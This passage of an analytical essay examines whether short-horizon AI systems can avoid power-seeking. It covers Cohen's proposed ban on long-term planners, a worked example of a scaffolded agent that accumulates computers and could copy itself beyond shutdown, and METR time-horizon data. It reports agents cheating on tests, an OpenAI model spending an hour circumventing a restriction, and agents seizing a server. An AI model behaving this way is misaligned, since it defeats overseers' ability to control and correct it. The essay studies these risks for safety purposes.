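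Barak suggested having one AI write the code and another test it, each with its own measure of success. Every proposal would have to promise a concrete gain, such as a faster website, that people could understand even if they couldn't follow the code. Christiano favoured trying this, but he compared it to laypeople settling a dispute between senior engineers at Amazon who care only about looking good that day. He thought people normally get good results from experts by building trust over long periods, which they couldn't do with such engineers.

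The two sides also disagreed about how common beyond-episode goals would have to be. Edelman said that his and Barak's thesis would fail only if training produced such goals extremely consistently, since otherwise people would still have some powerful short-term systems to use. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if such goals appeared only sometimes, but he said some of the problem would remain because people might have trouble telling which systems had them. He seems right to worry, because a defender that people wrongly believe to be short-sighted could do more damage than one they don't trust.

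### Research in short pieces

Companies may want AI systems that maximise next year's profit, but AI safety research may not require such systems. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could do much of this research over fairly short timescales. They could write papers for people and other AI systems to review, run brief experiments, look for bugs and test security. People could think about the long-term effects themselves.

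Some of the necessary work might be both long-term and beyond human ability. Carlsmith replies with the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for the next step, and the AI cares only about the reward for that answer. If the person can recognise good steps, and the AI can't seize control of the reward, its best policy is to suggest good steps. The person might make the billion dollars by following them, even though the AI has no long-term goal.

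This relies on steps being easier to check than to think of. If the person checking is easy to fool, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work. He doesn't expect plans for a takeover, because a takeover wouldn't increase the AI's immediate reward. Plans that only look good are less frightening than takeover plans, but they can still do a lot of harm.

Carlsmith accepts several doubts as fair. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may not have enough control over training to produce systems with only short-term goals. A powerful short-term system may also be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-term one. The method may not be competitive with training AI on long-term goals directly, and Carlsmith thinks people might well do that anyway.

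### A proposed ban on long-term planners

A law could reduce this competitive pressure by forbidding the more dangerous alternative. Michael Cohen, who led the work on BoMAI, proposed one with four colleagues in *Science* in 2024. It would bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The definition, which the Center for AI Policy read out in an interview with Cohen, covers algorithms that are designed to produce plans and that prefer one plan to another if they expect the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, adds that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build such agents.

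The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. Developers can't safely give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control and see whether it takes it. They could give it a fake one, but an agent capable of recognising the test would behave well until the opportunity was real. Cohen points out that years of successful tests on less capable agents would be no evidence about an agent that can recognise a test.

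Cohen accepts that the ban would also cover harmless agents. He thinks some long-term planners would be "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build them or tell them apart from dangerous ones. He would exempt systems if the computing power used to train them was too small to make them a threat. He would also exempt systems that only imitate people, because a perfect imitator would act no more competently than the people it copied. But he concedes that someone might be able to retrain an imitator to use abilities that imitation had kept hidden.

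Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares Cohen's concern about long-term planners but objects to using training computation to identify them. A model can gain much of its planning ability while in use by searching possible sequences of actions, and a separate program can direct the search. Measuring computation during use wouldn't solve the problem either, because a system can store results for later or share the work with other systems.

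Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that regulators limit agency itself. They define agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They suggest measuring these traits in a language model's internal activity and adjusting them by adding a signal to that activity, much as Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted a model's time preference. They have not yet tested the method, and it might miss persistence that comes from the program around the model.

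### How short steps add up to a long plan

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes modern AI agents as increasingly built around repeated calls to a model and its tools, with stored information and checks along the way. Such an agent can pursue a goal for months even if each call lasts a minute and the model optimises only for its current answer.

Suppose a program has twelve weeks to transcribe an archive. It has one computer, which can transcribe 100 pages a week. In any week, it can stop transcribing and get access to another computer, which adds 100 pages to its weekly output from then on. Each week the program does the following:

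1. It reads its notes on the work so far and the computers it has.
2. It asks the model for possible next steps.
3. For each step, it asks the model how many pages will be finished after week twelve if the program takes that step and then only transcribes.
4. It chooses the step with the highest forecast and tells the model to carry it out.
5. It records the result in its notes.

The model receives an immediate reward on each call for suggesting workable steps, forecasting accurately or completing the step it was given. It keeps no memory between calls.

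| Week | Computers | Forecast if it transcribes | Forecast if it adds a computer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 2,200 | Add |
| 2 | 2 | 2,200 | 3,000 | Add |
| 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 3,600 | Add |
| 4 | 4 | 3,600 | 4,000 | Add |
| 5 | 5 | 4,000 | 4,200 | Add |
| 6 | 6 | 4,200 | 4,200 | Tie |

If the program transcribes when there is a tie, it spends the remaining seven weeks transcribing and finishes 4,200 pages, compared with the 1,200 it would have finished with only its original computer. It spent the first five weeks gathering a resource that would be useful for almost any goal, even though no call to the model had an objective that extended into the following week.

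The program first has a reason to gather computers at step 4. The model only supplies forecasts, and the program's rule for choosing between them makes the long-term total matter. If the rule instead chose the step that would finish the most pages this week, the program with the same model would transcribe every week.

Once the program has chosen to add a computer, getting access becomes the model's short-term goal. If the owner refuses, the model has an immediate reason to get around the refusal, because its reward for that call depends on getting access. The program could also come to resist shutdown in this way, even though the model's reward for a call doesn't depend on whether more calls follow. If the model suggests copying the program to a machine that the operator can't switch off, and forecasts that this will get more pages finished, the program will choose to do it.

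*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that a system can't reliably reach distant targets if every obstacle diverts it to a different one, so it needs something to keep it on the same target. In the example, the notes and the selection rule do this. The argument may therefore be right about the whole system without showing that the model itself wants anything beyond its current reward.

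The program meets Cohen's definition of a long-term planning agent even if the model inside it does not. A limit on training computation would apply to the model but not to the program, which can be written without any training. The exemption for imitators raises a similar problem. Cohen says a chain of human imitators overseeing one another would amount to an organisation of humans, which he would welcome. But human organisations accumulate money and influence over many years, so a program built from exempt models might do the same.

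Carlsmith mentions AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a system that only makes plans is one line of code away from something frightening. Carlsmith answers that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a tool someone could misuse doesn't raise all the same concerns as a dangerous agent. The distinction is fair, but people who want long jobs done have an ordinary commercial reason to write that line. In Barak and Edelman's human-led firm, a person would make the choice at step 4. Replacing that person with a program would save time and money, and would make the firm's short-term systems part of a long-term planner.

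Gathering resources for the long job can also make the individual calls more dangerous. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter imagined a model whose only goal was to change its score in the computer's memory before the current episode ended. The model would have no reason to prepare a takeover. But if it had gained enough power through its normal work, it might one day be able to seize the computer immediately.

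### What separate steps still offer

A program made of short steps is easier to inspect and correct than a single far-sighted model. Its long-term goal is in a rule that people can read and change, whereas nobody can yet reliably find and edit a goal inside a trained model. People can also limit what it acquires. If the operators allow the transcription program only two computers, it will add one in the first week and finish 2,200 pages, 2,000 fewer than it would without the limit. The operators can see this loss and decide whether the extra safety is worth it.

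Separate calls to the model can also review each step before the program takes it. A reviewer that optimizes only its current answer gains nothing if the project gets another computer, so it has no incentive to hide a problem to help the project. This partly answers Christiano's concern about AI systems that side with the systems they are supposed to contain. This safeguard works only if the reviewer is short-sighted and its reward depends on judging well. A reviewer based on the same model that suggested the step may also overlook the same dangers.

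Reviewers need to see more than one step at a time, because each of the five requests for another computer might look reasonable by itself. Osogami points out that actions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination, and he proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before it has to consult a person. Regulators would allow a sequence of T actions only once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions were very safe.

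The effect of such a limit depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts down. The limit then works like a finite horizon. As in grab-or-build, the transcription program would gain by adding a computer only if it had at least three weeks. But if the program expects to continue after consulting someone, it can still plan for all twelve weeks, and its operators have to rely on that person to notice what the plan would lead to.

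Osogami leaves open which actions should count towards the limit. He would count agents' actions together if they pass work to one another, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. In ExploitGym, a separate limit for each agent would have missed much of what the agents did together.

Training methods also affect how much protection separate steps provide. Barak expected AI systems that work independently for long periods to consist of parts that each make progress people can understand. A self-driving car would cross the United States as a series of short trips, and its developers wouldn't train it by rewarding only its arrival in Los Angeles. Others expected developers to add at least some training on the final result. Christiano thought that a little of this would mostly make systems better at taking the same human-like steps. But he warned that if developers reward success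 at the whole job while penalising steps that look bad, the system may learn to disguise their purpose.

In the transcription example, training the model on the number of pages finished after twelve weeks would reward it for slanting its forecasts in favour of adding computers whenever that raised the total. To keep each call focused on the short term, developers would have to leave that total out of training, even if including it would get more pages transcribed.

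## How fast the tasks given to AI agents are lengthening

Commercial pressure to train AI systems on the final results of long jobs will probably grow as the systems become able to finish such jobs. METR, which investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face, publishes the best-known measurements of this ability. Its "task-completion time horizon" is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This is a measure of task difficulty, whereas a planning horizon is how far ahead a system looks.

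### How METR measures task length

METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with software and research tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

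It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. METR also publishes the task length at which the curve passes 80%.

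In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes (quoted in tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points determine the curve, with b at about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The last figure is an extrapolation that METR doesn't make. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

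A model can consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also wants each task to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By this rule, the transcription program's twelve-week job is a short task done thousands of times, even though the program planned for all twelve weeks.

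### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January 2026 on a larger set of 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval, where given |
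|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on which models are included. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR's larger set of tasks gave 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

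METR made those January estimates before it found a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less. The 89-day doubling time is therefore probably slightly too short.

A bigger difficulty is that METR has too few tasks hard enough for the newest agents. It estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, which requires tasks that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. David Rein of METR had already said that the description of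 Claude Opus 4.6's measurement as "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

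### How much weight the numbers can bear

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

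Equal steps on METR's chart may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, but difficulty rises steadily with length above that range. An agent therefore needs a much smaller improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

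Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measure more thoroughly. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are too unlike real work because a program scores them, no other agents take part, and few penalize mistakes. METR concedes much of this. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, but the absolute task lengths were very different.

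The November tests of judgement are consistent with this. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But they rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent program (METR, 2026). An agent that gets the hidden answers to a twenty-hour task hasn't done work that would take a person twenty hours. But the attempt to cheat is relevant to power-seeking, because the agent sought access instead of doing the task.

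Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate at completing research tasks on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

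Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's series are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections imply. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a task takes someone new to the problem. An expert who knows the field might need only a tenth as long, so this explains at most a factor of ten. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which could explain some of the remaining gap and would slow the measured growth.

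Naam makes a good case against reading METR's chart as a schedule for automating real jobs. His figures are weaker evidence against the claim that the tasks are lengthening, because OpenAI's success rate on its four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled in seven months.

### How long agents work between interruptions

The time an agent spends working is a separate quantity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports it for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, timing each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back a little.

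That growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent or given it more ambitious projects. Experienced Claude Code users let it act without asking for approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns versus about 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

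Some agents run for much longer. In late 2025 Anthropic said that Claude could work unattended for more than 30 hours (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). OpenAI's agents now run for 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 46 hours of agent time in one day, possible only because researchers run several agents at once, so the total is weak evidence of how long any single agent runs.

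OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built for long runs, whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. In one case it spent about an hour getting past a restriction to finish part of a task that earlier models had given up on.

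OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can halt it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The monitor is meant to address the same problem Osogami raised, that actions which look harmless one at a time may be dangerous together.

### Human hours and planning horizons

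None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent plans or what it cares about. The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, according to METR (2026). One of the original paper's main authors warned there in January 2026 that people often misread it as the time an AI can work independently.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time a task takes a person can be far longer than the time it takes an agent. At ten times human speed, an agent finishes a forty-hour working week in four hours and an eight-hour day in 48 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours, while in Anthropic's own data only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic treats these figures as measures of different things, the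 first of the difficulty of test tasks and the second of how long an agent works in practice, with users around to interrupt it.

Running time is closer to what matters for power-seeking, because an agent that stops after a minute has little time to acquire anything during that run. But how long an agent runs is not the same as how far ahead it plans. The persistence OpenAI saw would fit an agent that has a week to finish its present task and cares only about finishing it, but it would also fit an agent with plans for next year. We can't tell which from the length of the run.

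### From longer tasks to longer goals

People who worry about these trends often reason that longer tasks will lead developers to train agents on longer episodes, which will give the agents longer-term goals. Each step in this reasoning has weaker evidence than the one before it.

That tasks are lengthening is well supported, at least for software and research work that a program can check.

There is some evidence that training episodes are lengthening too. To reward a model for the result of a long task, developers have to let it finish the task. OpenAI trained its July model for long-running tasks, and when it found that its models forgot instructions during long runs, it trained the model to remember them. OpenAI doesn't say how long those training runs lasted. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement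 learning over a week at most. Longer tasks don't necessarily require longer episodes. A faster agent fits more human work into the same episode, and developers can train on short pieces of a job and use a program to join them.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with the blocked camera showed that training on rewards later in an episode can reinforce the earlier steps that prepare for them. If an episode lasts a week, training can therefore favour an action on Monday that leads to a reward on Friday.

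The evidence on whether longer episodes give models goals that reach beyond the episode is mostly argument, with hardly any measurement. Carlsmith expects longer episodes to raise the risk somewhat. Shah predicts that models trained on week-long tasks will learn to grab short-term reward, and won't develop the ambitious long-term goals that the standard argument for power-seeking depends on. He seems right that nothing in such training directly rewards concern for next year. But a week is long enough to matter even if an agent wants only its reward, since the agents in the July attack took much less time than that to turn working credentials into control of a server. A week is still well short of the month or more that Carlsmith has in mind.

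### Two routes to the break-even horizon

Suppose an agent plans only to the end of its run, and acquiring extra access takes k minutes and then doubles its rate of output. By the break-even formula, getting that access is worthwhile only if the run is longer than 2k minutes.

This example starts from two measured times. The agent's run lasts 45 minutes, like the longest Claude Code turns, and getting access takes 60 minutes, as long as OpenAI's model took to get past a restriction. The example uses only the length of that effort, which completed part of a task and didn't double anything. The agent would need a run of more than 120 minutes, but it has 45. The example then assumes that every four months the length of the run doubles, the time needed to get access halves, or both. Four months is close to METR's doubling times, but nobody has shown that running times or the speed of acquiring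 access follow the same trend.

| What changes | Start | After 4 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run: length / break-even | 45 / 120 | 90 / 120 | 180 / 120 |
| Faster access: length / break-even | 45 / 120 | 45 / 60 | 45 / 30 |
| Both: length / break-even | 45 / 120 | 90 / 60 | 180 / 30 |

Either change alone takes the agent past the threshold by the eighth month, and both together take it past by the fourth. In the second row, the agent's task and planning horizon stay the same, so someone tracking only task length would miss the change.

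The rows treat the length of the run and the speed of getting access as independent, but a faster agent will usually finish its task sooner as well. If it does both ten times as fast as a person, the speed cancels out, and the break-even point depends on how the task compares with the work of getting access in human hours. On a forty-hour task, getting access that doubles output is worthwhile if it would take a person less than twenty hours, whether the agent needs four days or four hours for the whole job. This comparison is the only place where METR's unit bears directly on the break-even calculation, and it assumes that the agent cares about the task until the end.

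The agent's speed doesn't cancel out when it has to wait for other people, for instance to approve an account. A faster agent then has less incentive to seek power, because its run is shorter but the wait is just as long.

METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its curve also roughly shows how often an agent could complete a break-in of a given difficulty. An agent with a longer time horizon would succeed at the same break-in more often, which makes the attempt more worthwhile even if the agent plans no further ahead.
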